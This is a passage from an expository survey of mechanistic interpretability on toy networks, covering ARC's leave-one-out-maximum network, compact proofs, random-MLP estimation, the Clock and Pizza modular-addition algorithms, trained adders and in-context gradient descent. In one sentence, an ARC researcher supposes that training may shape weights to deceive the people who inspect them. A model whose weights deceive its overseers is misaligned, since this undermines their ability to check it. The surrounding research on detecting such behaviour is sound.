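In the last row, adding the latest number, 2, back to units 6, 7 and 1 gives 3, 5 and 5. These are, in order, the maximum without the 5, the maximum of all the numbers, and the maximum without the 1. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

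ARC continued the pattern by hand to build a network with 22 hidden units. The network computes the leave-one-out maximum for each of the ten positions and uses these maxima to reach 99% accuracy.

### Why the 22-unit network does not explain the trained one

ARC does not count the hand-built network as an explanation of the trained one, even though the case for building is about as strong here as it gets. The hand-built network has the same kind of architecture and does the task better, and its central idea came from the trained weights.

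Most of the trained network's units have no known counterpart in the hand-built network. ARC could interpret five of the 16 units, and most of the other 11 have many strong connections. A complete one-to-one match is impossible because the hand-built network has six more units than the trained one. The trained network might encode several leave-one-out maxima in overlapping combinations of units, or it might compute the answer another way. The hand-built network works equally well in either case, so we can't use it to determine which is true.

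The account of the five units is also approximate. Their weights are only close to whole numbers, and some weights that the derivation treats as zero are small but nonzero. Unit 1 takes its input from four units that are themselves approximations. ARC found that these errors matter more as the units become more complex, and it has not explained how they add up over ten numbers.

The hand-built network most clearly falls short in explaining the trained network's failures. The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of sequences and the hand-built network on 1%, so on at least 3.7% of all sequences the trained network fails where the hand-built one succeeds. Using the hand-built network's 99% accuracy as an estimate of the trained network's would be 3.7 percentage points too high. Running the trained network on only 33 random sequences would typically give an estimate about as close.

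ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with no more error than sampling gives for the same amount of computation. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, the method has to work on average over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights or, better, over networks trained from different random starts. ARC says it would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

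### Attempts by readers

Two readers of ARC's post have published partial analyses of the 432-weight network. One studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a simple formula that accounts for about 99% of the variation in the values feeding into them. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. This fits the derivation above, since a leave-one-out unit switches from the largest number to the second-largest when the number it omits is the largest. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce the formula and had not examined most of the other units.

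Martin Keane studied the whole network and found that removing almost any unit badly hurt its accuracy, so the 11 unexplained units are not redundant. When he set every number in a sequence to zero except the two largest, accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers, though such sequences are very unlike the ones it normally receives.

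Keane also found that the network behaves differently depending on whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first. The hidden values follow a spiral over time, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller correction then helps separate the position of the largest number from that of the second-largest. Once he knew which ReLU units were active at each step, he could treat the network as linear and combine the remaining steps into a single matrix. He needed a different matrix for each ordered pair of positions, or 90 for a sequence of ten.

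This goes well beyond what ARC derived from the weights and describes a mechanism that nobody would guess from the 22-unit network. But it does not estimate accuracy. Much of it rests on patterns Keane observed by running the network, and a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those patterns from the weights. He thought he was getting close to a solution, but nobody appears to have published one since.

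The software package *candle-mi 0.1.8* offers "surprise accounting" for AlgZoo networks. It runs the network on random inputs and reports how often the answers match a proposed explanation, whereas ARC counts bits. The only explanation it supplies is a function that always gives the correct answer, so the rate of agreement is the network's accuracy, measured by sampling, and would be the same for any equally accurate network.

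### Proving a minimum accuracy

ARC asks for a good estimate of the accuracy. A stricter demand would be a proof that the accuracy is at least some figure. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is possible for a small transformer that has to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starts, and the copies had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

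They first worked out how the networks find the largest of four numbers. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 8,000.

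The simplest proof does not use the explanation and runs the network on every possible sequence, nearly 17 million of them. Shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid most of this work. One is called the cubic proof because its work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It splits the network into separate paths, considers only sequences with at most three different numbers, and assumes the numbers appear in the worst possible order. A family of even shorter proofs relies more heavily on the explanation.

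| Proof | Approximate operations | Proven minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A sub-cubic proof | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than checking every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, with some evidence that more faithful explanations give better bounds for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations produced by any method.

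The grade also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. When Gross and colleagues dropped one technique from the sub-cubic proof, the bound fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the network and the explanation were unchanged and the proof required about as much computation. A low bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation unless there is good reason to think the proof made full use of it.

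A deeper problem with scaling this up is that worst-case errors accumulate, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key obstacle. A proof is like a harsh ablation that replaces everything the explanation leaves out with the most damaging values possible. In the trained network, the omitted parts are mostly small and may largely cancel out, but unless someone can prove that they cancel, the bound has to allow for all of them adding to the error. Over many components, these worst-case errors grow until the bound is worthless.

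ARC supported the work on compact proofs but concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. It points out that a lack of structure is often very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that one in ten digits of π is a zero, though almost everyone expects it because the digits look random. The analysis of curve detectors in InceptionV1 depends on a similar assumption, that no unknown "anti-curve detector" cancels the effect of the known connections.

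ARC proposes to make such assumptions openly and revise them if someone points out further structure. It tried this on the transformer that finds the largest number, following roughly the same reasoning as the cubic proof but estimating the errors instead of assuming the worst. According to ARC, the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. Unlike a valid proof, however, such an estimate can be wrong without warning if it overlooks some structure.

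### Estimates for networks that have learned nothing

ARC's best result so far concerns networks before training, when their weights are still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), ordinary feed-forward networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The method uses the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over random inputs from a bell curve, without running the network on any input.

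In the first layer, for example, you can calculate each unit's average output from its weights without running the network. Each unit takes a weighted sum of independent bell-curve inputs, so the sum also follows a bell curve, with a variance σ² equal to the sum of the squared weights. The average after ReLU is then exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

Later layers are harder because ReLU distorts the bell curve and makes the units depend on one another. The method tracks these effects with cumulants, a series of statistics that describe a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second are the variances and covariances. The third and higher ones are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one. At each layer, the method calculates the cumulants from the previous layer's cumulants and the weights, and ignores any above a chosen order K. For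 wide networks, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*^K, where *n* is the number of units in each layer.

Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof treats the number of layers as fixed and covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Their experiments used ReLU with 256 units per layer. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they fell behind sampling when K reached 4.

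The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that the average output became the probability that a unit's value exceeds 3. They compared their method with sampling that used about as much computation, enough for 5,695 runs. Once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than answering zero. Their method was still within about 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower.

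These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has yet optimised the code for real hardware. It is also unknown whether any mechanistic method can match sampling for random networks that are narrow or very deep.

The most important limit is that these networks have not learned anything. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the inductive step still to come. The method works because random weights keep the distribution of hidden values close to a bell curve, so a few low-order cumulants capture most of what matters about it. Training can make particular higher-order effects important, and the method would then discard the effects that need explaining. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network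 to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the network being trained was no longer random.

ARC proposes giving the estimator advice about which higher-order effects to track, and updating that advice at every step of training. It has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the output weights. It still has no method that competes with sampling for the 432-weight recurrent network, where training has changed weights throughout the network.

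### Explanations that nobody can read

An estimate that met ARC's standard might not help anyone understand what the network is doing, which is the usual reason for wanting an explanation. A long calculation that ends in "95.3%" could leave a person understanding no more than before.

ARC expects large networks to contain structure far too complicated for a person to understand. It imagines explanations in a formal language that may be as long as the network and equally unreadable. An algorithm would read the explanation and estimate the network's accuracy from it. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

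Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. If someone wants to know how often a network will do something catastrophic, a reliable number is more useful than a readable account that leaves out rare cases. But someone who wants to repair a network, or learn a new method from it, needs to know which parts do what. ARC's analysis served both purposes for the ten-weight network, but it may not for a large one.

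It is also unclear what makes an estimate mechanistic. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher, speaking for himself, admits that ARC has no clear definition of the word. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole network or any part of it. This excludes much ordinary interpretability research, including any claim that two units are related because their values were correlated on a hundred inputs.

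### One number on one distribution

Because accuracy is a single number, an explanation can predict it correctly for the wrong reasons. Two errors in the explanation might cancel out, or the explanation might just contain the answer. ARC noticed that its first version of the matching sampling principle allowed the second problem, since the advice given to the estimator could consist of only the correct average.

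The revised version requires the estimator to answer many questions about the same network. It splits the input into two parts, a context *c* and a remainder *x*. The estimator sees a random *c* and has to estimate the average output over all *x*. For the 432-weight network, *c* might be the first three numbers in the sequence, and the question would be how accurate the network is on sequences that begin that way. ARC's requirement is that, on average over *c*,

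(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output over *x*),

using no more computation, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network. The advice has to be short, at most a constant multiple of the size of the network, so it cannot list the answer for every context. An explanation whose errors happened to cancel in the overall average would probably fail on many of the separate questions.

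This answers much of the objection, but only for questions chosen at random. ARC explicitly excludes questions that someone has picked to defeat the estimator. If a network misbehaved in only one context in a billion, the misbehaviour would have almost no effect on the average over *c*. To learn about it, one would have to ask about it directly, for instance by estimating its probability instead of the network's accuracy.

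Choosing the input distribution is a separate difficulty. AlgZoo's accuracies are for numbers drawn from a bell curve, and they could be different for other sequences. No formula describes what people will type into a language model, so any estimate has to rely on examples, which seems to bring back the sampling that ARC wanted to avoid.

The ARC researcher replies that we can use samples to learn about the world but not about the network, because training has shaped the network's weights to look good to us, and perhaps to deceive us, while nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. In the simplest case, we might know that the inputs follow a bell curve but not where it is centred. We would use samples to estimate the centre, then deduce the network's average output from its weights. ARC has spent very little time on realistic versions of this problem.

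Even if a good explanation always exists, it may be hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could efficiently find an explanation by studying the finished weights. ARC therefore wants to follow the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms, taking at most a constant factor longer than training itself.

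This departs significantly from the idea that one can explain a trained network by reading its weights, because it treats the history of the weights as part of the evidence. So far it is mostly a plan. The same researcher wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

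## Does training find the network a person would build? Evidence from arithmetic

Interpretability researchers have probably studied modular addition more closely than any other toy problem. Adding modulo 12 means dividing the sum by 12 and keeping the remainder, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Most experiments use a prime number p instead of 12. The network receives two numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1, scores every candidate answer c, and outputs the one with the highest score.

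Someone building such a network by hand might start from ordinary addition: add a and b, then subtract p if the sum is too large. Two ReLU units are enough:

s = a + b − p ReLU(a + b − p + 1) + p ReLU(a + b − p).

With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 becomes 9 − 21 + 14 = 2. If s is this result, the output layer can then score each candidate answer c as 2cs − c², which is highest when c equals s.

When researchers looked inside trained networks, they found sines and cosines instead. This is understandable because the networks receive each number as a separate label, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, and modular addition treats the numbers as points on a circle.

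### Weights made of waves

People can build networks out of waves too. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a complete set of weights for a network with one hidden layer, whose units square their input instead of applying ReLU. Each hidden unit has a frequency w, which is a whole multiple of 2π/p, and two shifts, φ and ψ. It computes

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))²,

and its weight to candidate c is cos(wc + φ + ψ).

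Expanding the square gives several waves, one of which is cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ). Multiplying this wave by the output weight produces the term ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), which contains neither shift. Every other term contains a shift. Gromov chooses the shifts at random, so with enough units those terms nearly cancel. The terms without shifts all equal ½ when c is the right answer and largely cancel when it is not.

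Gromov then trained the same architecture. The trained weights were also waves with roughly random shifts, and the output shift was close to φ + ψ, as in his formula. They were noisier than the hand-chosen weights, but the trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer hidden units. Gromov's explanation is that training can adjust the shifts so that the unwanted terms cancel, whereas his construction leaves the cancellation to chance. So the construction correctly predicts the general form of the trained weights but underestimates how accurate a network of a given size can be.

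*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) also found similar weights in networks trained to add four numbers at once. Gromov's weights seemed to work with ReLU too, although he had no proof. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that weights of this form give the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of ReLU units grows. But *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves much the same for networks built partly or wholly from square waves, which jump between two values, so a correct answer doesn't show which wave shape a network uses.

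Gromov's architecture learned to multiply modulo p through training, but he could not find a formula for the weights. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), transformers do this task by turning multiplication into addition. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, they can be multiplied by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Earlier analyses looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order and found a mixture of every frequency. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain.

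### The Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) started from trained weights instead of a hand-built network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers modulo 113. It soon memorised those pairs but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

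The algorithm that they read from the weights later became known as the Clock. It first turns each number into an angle, placing a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. It then multiplies coordinates to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Finally, the output layer multiplies these by cos wc and sin wc and adds the results, so the score for candidate c is

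cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c)).

At a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the rest score lower, but some wrong answers score almost 1. The transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113. At the first of these, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, that candidate's total score is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

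Nanda and colleagues found this structure throughout the network. The output layer depends almost entirely on ten directions in the hidden layer's activity, two for each frequency. The cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93% to 98% of the variation in activity along each direction.

They then tested the explanation by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, and deleting them made the network worse than guessing. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas that each use sines and cosines of a single frequency, which raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

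This is strong evidence that the network scores candidates using waves in a + b − c, but weaker evidence about the multiplication in the middle of the computation. A transformer can multiply in its attention layer, because the attention weights that scale the values also depend on the input. ReLU units do not multiply, and according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, how they came to produce the products remained unexplained.

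### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers modulo 59 and found that some of them avoid multiplication. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then take the midpoint of the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction gives half the summed angle, or the opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. The network must therefore double the angle and ignore the sign. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. ReLU units compute absolute values easily, as in the difference network for XOR. Setting t to w(a + b)/2 gives approximately

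|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)),

and doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The output layer then works as in the Clock, so the two algorithms give these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues chose the name because the midpoints lie inside the circle, where each answer has its own pair of opposite slices. The extra factor depends only on the difference between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, all of the following pairs add up to 2:

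| a, b | Difference | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11, 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10, 4 | 6 | 1 | **0** |

In the last row, the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and every candidate scores zero. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Pizza networks compensate by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles was 100% accurate.

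Both complete networks were 100% accurate, so Zhong and colleagues compared the scores that each gave to the right answer. They measured how much this score varies among pairs with the same difference, as a fraction of its overall variation. In a Pizza network the fraction should be near zero, because the difference largely determines the score. It was 0.17 in one network and 0.85 in the other. They also isolated single circles in the first network, where the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

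A second measure compares how the scores respond to small changes in the two inputs' positions. A Pizza network first adds the positions, so moving either one has the same effect. A Clock network multiplies them, so the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. The average similarity between the two effects was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second.

The architecture affects which algorithm training produces. Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with a fixed version that gives every position the same weight. Training usually produced the Pizza when the fixed version dominated and the Clock when ordinary attention did. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the other layers more capable but adds little to attention, since each attention weight is still a single number.

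Many networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. The threshold for counting as a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have been close. But others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze later.

### One algorithm or two?

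*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem implies that the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number below 91. If they are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and the two groups share only one number below 91.

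A wave can pick out such a group. Modulo 66, a wave that completes 11 cycles repeats every six numbers, so a unit that follows it responds equally to 1, 7 and 13. With a prime modulus there are no exact groups, but each wave is still high on some numbers and low on others, and waves of several frequencies together single out the answer.

The paper supports this with experiments on both kinds of transformer and on ordinary feed-forward networks. In the first layer of each, most hidden units received the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. Replacing the units with exact sums of this form left accuracy at 100% in most settings tried. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicted, and networks trained modulo 66 more often used frequencies that pick out exact groups.

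An overlapping group of researchers, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the values entering the hidden units. In both networks, these values formed the disc of midpoints that defines the Pizza. They also prove that first-layer units of this kind produce a disc if the two waves always share a shift, and a doughnut-shaped surface if the shifts are independent. Neither case gives the Clock's circle, and they conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Gromov's hand-chosen weights have independent shifts, so they produce the doughnut-shaped surface.

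This is persuasive about the first layer, but it does not explain why the two networks differ so much on the measures that Zhong and colleagues used. Both networks might start from midpoints, and later steps might remove more of the dependence on a − b in one than in the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* allows for "very different pizza or clock circuits" within its general procedure, so the dispute is partly about how much detail an algorithm should include. The general procedure is too coarse to predict which pairs a network will handle poorly, because it does not determine which pairs get weak scores.

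Papers from 2026 still describe the learned algorithms differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* treats rotation around a circle as the fully established explanation, whereas *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* lists the Clock, the Pizza and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as separate algorithms.

### A contest for the smallest adder

Ordinary addition lets us compare building and training more directly, because people have competed at both. The contest, AdderBoard, began when Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add ten-digit numbers. Claude Code's had 6,080 parameters (weights and any other adjustable numbers), and Codex's had 1,644. Other people soon found much smaller ones.

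An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. Random sums contain few long chains of carries, so the checking program adds ten chosen cases. The network must use attention and write the answer one digit at a time, and the program that runs it may not do any of the arithmetic. A number the network uses in several places counts once, and fixed codes for positions in the sequence do not count.

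The contest ranks hand-coded and trained entries separately. Contestants may set hand-coded weights however they like, but must obtain trained weights with a method that would also work on other tasks. By April 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62, and both got every test sum right.

### Seeing a carry coming

The hard part of addition is the carry, because a single digit at the far right can change every digit of the answer. One hand-coded entry, with 36 parameters, handles carries with attention weights that shrink tenfold with each step of distance. It does this by lowering the attention score by ln 10, about 2.3, per step before softmax.

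This lets the network find a carry in one step, without working through the places in order. In 275 + 726, for example, the digits in the hundreds, tens and ones places add up to 9, 9 and 11. Weighting these sums by a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth gives 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.011 = 1.001. A total of at least 1 means there is a carry into the thousands. For 275 + 724, the total is 0.999, so there is no carry.

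With ten digits, the trick may require the network to distinguish 1 from 0.9999999999, and ordinary single-precision numbers are accurate to only about seven digits. The entry uses double precision, which is accurate to about 16.

Other hand-coded entries save parameters in the step that chooses which digit to write. Several use a parabola, as in the formula 2cs − c² above, so that one value of s yields all ten scores without separate weights for each digit. The 10-parameter record generates its representations of the digits from a short formula and reuses them to score the answer.

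Training can find something like the tenfold weights. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (2026), Ziming Liu first worked out a construction by hand that uses three places at a time, with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. He then trained a 181-parameter network of a similar design, and its first layer learned weights in roughly that ratio, with similar weights for the two digits in each place. The resemblance is less surprising because Liu had chosen an architecture that suits the construction. The network uses a fixed window instead of attention, so it would not qualify for the contest.

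Liu puts the accuracy of his hand construction at 99.5%, because it fails only when a carry passes through several places in a row. That figure seems to be per digit. Eight digits of a ten-digit sum can go wrong this way, so only about 96% of whole sums would be right.

### Making training succeed more often

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained adder with 57 parameters. The record in the April ranking is 62, and Zarechnev's best entry there has 67. He started from another contestant's 242-parameter network and removed parameters in twelve steps, checking after each step that training still led to perfect accuracy on the contest's test.

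For a while, only about one training run in ten succeeded. Sums with long carries are rare among random examples, so Zarechnev added extra ones and removed them once the network was getting over 90% of individual digits right. Accuracy then fell, which brought the extra examples back, and the cycle repeated. He then raised the setting for the share of such examples from 0.3 to 0.8 and phased them out on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. All three runs with these changes succeeded.

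If the chance of success had still been one in ten, three successes in a row would have happened only one time in a thousand, so the improvement is probably real. Three runs are too few to show that the curriculum always works, since a curriculum that worked half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight. Zarechnev changed the share and the schedule together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, though he considers the schedule critical.

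The architecture had barely changed, from 75 parameters to 74, so whether training could find a solution depended mainly on which examples the network was trained on and when.

### Why the two records differ

The hand-coded record proves that a transformer with 10 parameters can represent ten-digit addition, and the trained record shows that at least one training method can find a solution with 62. Neither record rules out a smaller network. Early contestants saw accuracy drop sharply when they trained networks with fewer than about 800 parameters, but within months people were training adders less than a tenth of that size.

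A trained network is likely to differ somewhat from one a person would build, because a person can set an attention slope to exactly the right value and leave out everything else, whereas training has to reach that value by small steps from a random start. Spare parameters make training easier, as the third hidden unit did for XOR. Liu points out that weights differing by factors of ten are hard to learn, and that a ReLU unit with an unlucky start may stay at zero throughout training.

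We can learn little about training from the size of the gap, though, because it also depends on how small an adder people have managed to build by hand. When Zarechnev wrote, he took the smallest hand-coded adders to have 36 to 40 parameters, which made his trained network about 1.4 times as large. People have since hand-coded an adder with 10 parameters, and his network is 5.7 times as large as that one.

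The comparison came out the other way for Gromov's networks, where the trained ones needed fewer hidden units than his construction. He chose random shifts to simplify the mathematics, whereas AdderBoard contestants try to use as few parameters as possible. A fairer test would take one architecture for which someone has already found working weights by hand, train it from many random starts and count how often it succeeds. AdderBoard does not do this, because its hand-coded and trained records use different architectures.

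### Do the trained adders use another algorithm?

Parameter counts don't show whether two networks use the same algorithm either. Zarechnev saved four parameters by fixing the position codes at values close to those training had found, such as 3.5 instead of 3.56. A network could use the same algorithm after such a change. He later saved ten parameters by using one set of weights for three purposes, and by his account the network then learned a different way to handle carries.

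Zarechnev has read the weights of his own networks, which gives some evidence about how they work. The 57-parameter adder places the ten digits along an arc of a circle, about 7.7 degrees apart. The arc does the same job as the hand-coded parabola. On either curve, each digit lies furthest out in some direction, so a hidden value pointing in that direction gives that digit the highest score. The arc came only partly from training. An earlier version of the architecture allowed any ellipse, training made it almost exactly a circle, and Zarechnev then built the circle into the design. He also borrowed part of the attention layer from a hand-coded entry, so some of the resemblance between trained and hand-built adders comes from their designers.

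He interprets the two hidden units as carry detectors, and a version with only one got 60% of digits right. There are at least two ways to detect a carry. One is to look ahead at all the smaller places, as the 36-parameter entry does. Another is to use the answer written so far, which is possible because Zarechnev's networks write the smallest place first. If the digits in the previous place were x and y, and the network wrote z, that place produced a carry exactly when x + y − z is positive. For example, if the digits were 9 and 0 and the network wrote 0, a carry must have come in and another gone out.

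Zarechnev designed the network to look ahead but reports that the 57-parameter version uses the digits already written. If he is right, it finds carries differently from the 36-parameter entry, even though both get every test sum right. One could check this without looking at the weights, by changing a digit the network has written. For example, if the previous digits are 5 and 4 and no carry comes in, the network should write 9. If that 9 is replaced with a 0 before the network writes the next digit, a network that finds carries from its own answer should add 1 to the next digit, while one that looks ahead at the inputs should not.

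## Does in-context learning match the hand-built construction?

An adder's weights fix the one task it does. A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 and ends with "4 →", the model may output 12.

The network must work out the rule from the examples while its weights stay fixed. In 2022 two groups proposed that its layers do this with something like gradient descent, the procedure that training uses to set the weights, but applied to a small model of the examples within a single run of the network. Both groups described weights that would do this. There is good evidence that training produces such weights in very small networks trained on regression problems, but the evidence for language models is much weaker.

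### A layer that takes one step

The simpler construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose that we want to fit the rule y = wx to N examples, starting from a guess w₀. With half the average squared error as the loss, one step of gradient descent adds

(η/N) Σ (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ) xᵢ

to the guess, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

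The construction uses linear attention, which is ordinary attention without the softmax. Each example is one token holding the pair (x, y), and the query, whose answer we want, is a token holding (x, 0). For each token, the layer multiplies its query vector by the key of every example, uses the results to weight the examples' values, and adds the total to the token after multiplying by a matrix P. The weights are

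```
W_K = W_Q = [1  0]    W_V = [0   0]    P = (η/N) × [1  0]
            [0  0]          [w₀ -1]                [0  1]
```

The keys and queries keep x and drop y. The value of each example is w₀x − y, the error of the starting guess. If w₀ is 0, the layer subtracts

(η/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ × x

from the second number of a token whose input is x.

For the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), the sum is 1 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 15. With η = 0.2, the factor in front is 0.1, so one step of gradient descent moves w from 0 to 1.5. The layer subtracts 1.5 times x from every token:

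| | First example | Second example | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Second number at the start | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1.5 | 3 | −6 |
| After two layers | 0.75 | 1.5 | **−9** |

The output layer reverses the sign of the query's number, so the prediction after one layer is 6, which is what w = 1.5 gives. The right answer is 12. The example tokens now hold the part of each y that the rule has not yet accounted for, so a second identical layer takes another step, to w = 2.25 and a prediction of 9. Changing the data has the same effect on the prediction as updating w, which the network never stores.

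### Comparing the trained layer with the construction

The hand-built construction proves that linear attention can do gradient descent. To test whether training produces the same solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. Each problem had its own randomly drawn rule and ten examples, each with ten input numbers. They chose the learning rate that worked best for the construction, then compared it with the trained layer on 10,000 new problems.

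The predictions and sensitivities were almost identical. Sensitivity measures how much the prediction changes when the query's input changes slightly. For a linear rule, it is the slope the layer has in effect learned, such as 1.5 in the example above.

Both comparisons cover only outputs, and von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms could still differ, so they also compared the weights. Only certain products of the matrices affect the output, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. After a single correction for scale, the trained products looked the same as the hand-set ones.

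They also averaged the trained and hand-set weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as either. Averaging usually fails when two networks work differently. For example, averaging the weights of the sum and difference networks for XOR produces a network that returns −0.25 for (0, 1) instead of 1.

The trained and hand-built layers also failed in the same way on large inputs. When von Oswald and colleagues used larger inputs than the trained layer had seen in training, its loss rose along with that of gradient descent. In the worked example, if the inputs were five times larger, with the same rule and learning rate, one step would move w to 37.5 instead of 3.

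In this case the hand-built layer is a good explanation of the trained one, though the architecture allows few alternatives. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that for random linear problems, one linear attention layer achieves its lowest possible loss by taking one step of gradient descent. The proof is about the best weights, and training might not reach them. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, some runs barely improved for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped to the level of gradient descent.

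### When two layers beat two steps

Plain gradient descent stopped fitting as soon as von Oswald and colleagues added layers, because the trained networks did better than the same number of steps. A variant that they call GD++ fitted well. It changes the inputs as well as the outputs, replacing each x with

x − γXXᵀx,

where XXᵀ records how much the inputs vary in each direction and γ is an adjustable number.

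GD++ helps because the learning rate has to be small enough for the direction with the most variation, which slows progress in the others. If the variation in a direction is λ, GD++ changes it to λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, variations of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81, so a single learning rate suits both directions better.

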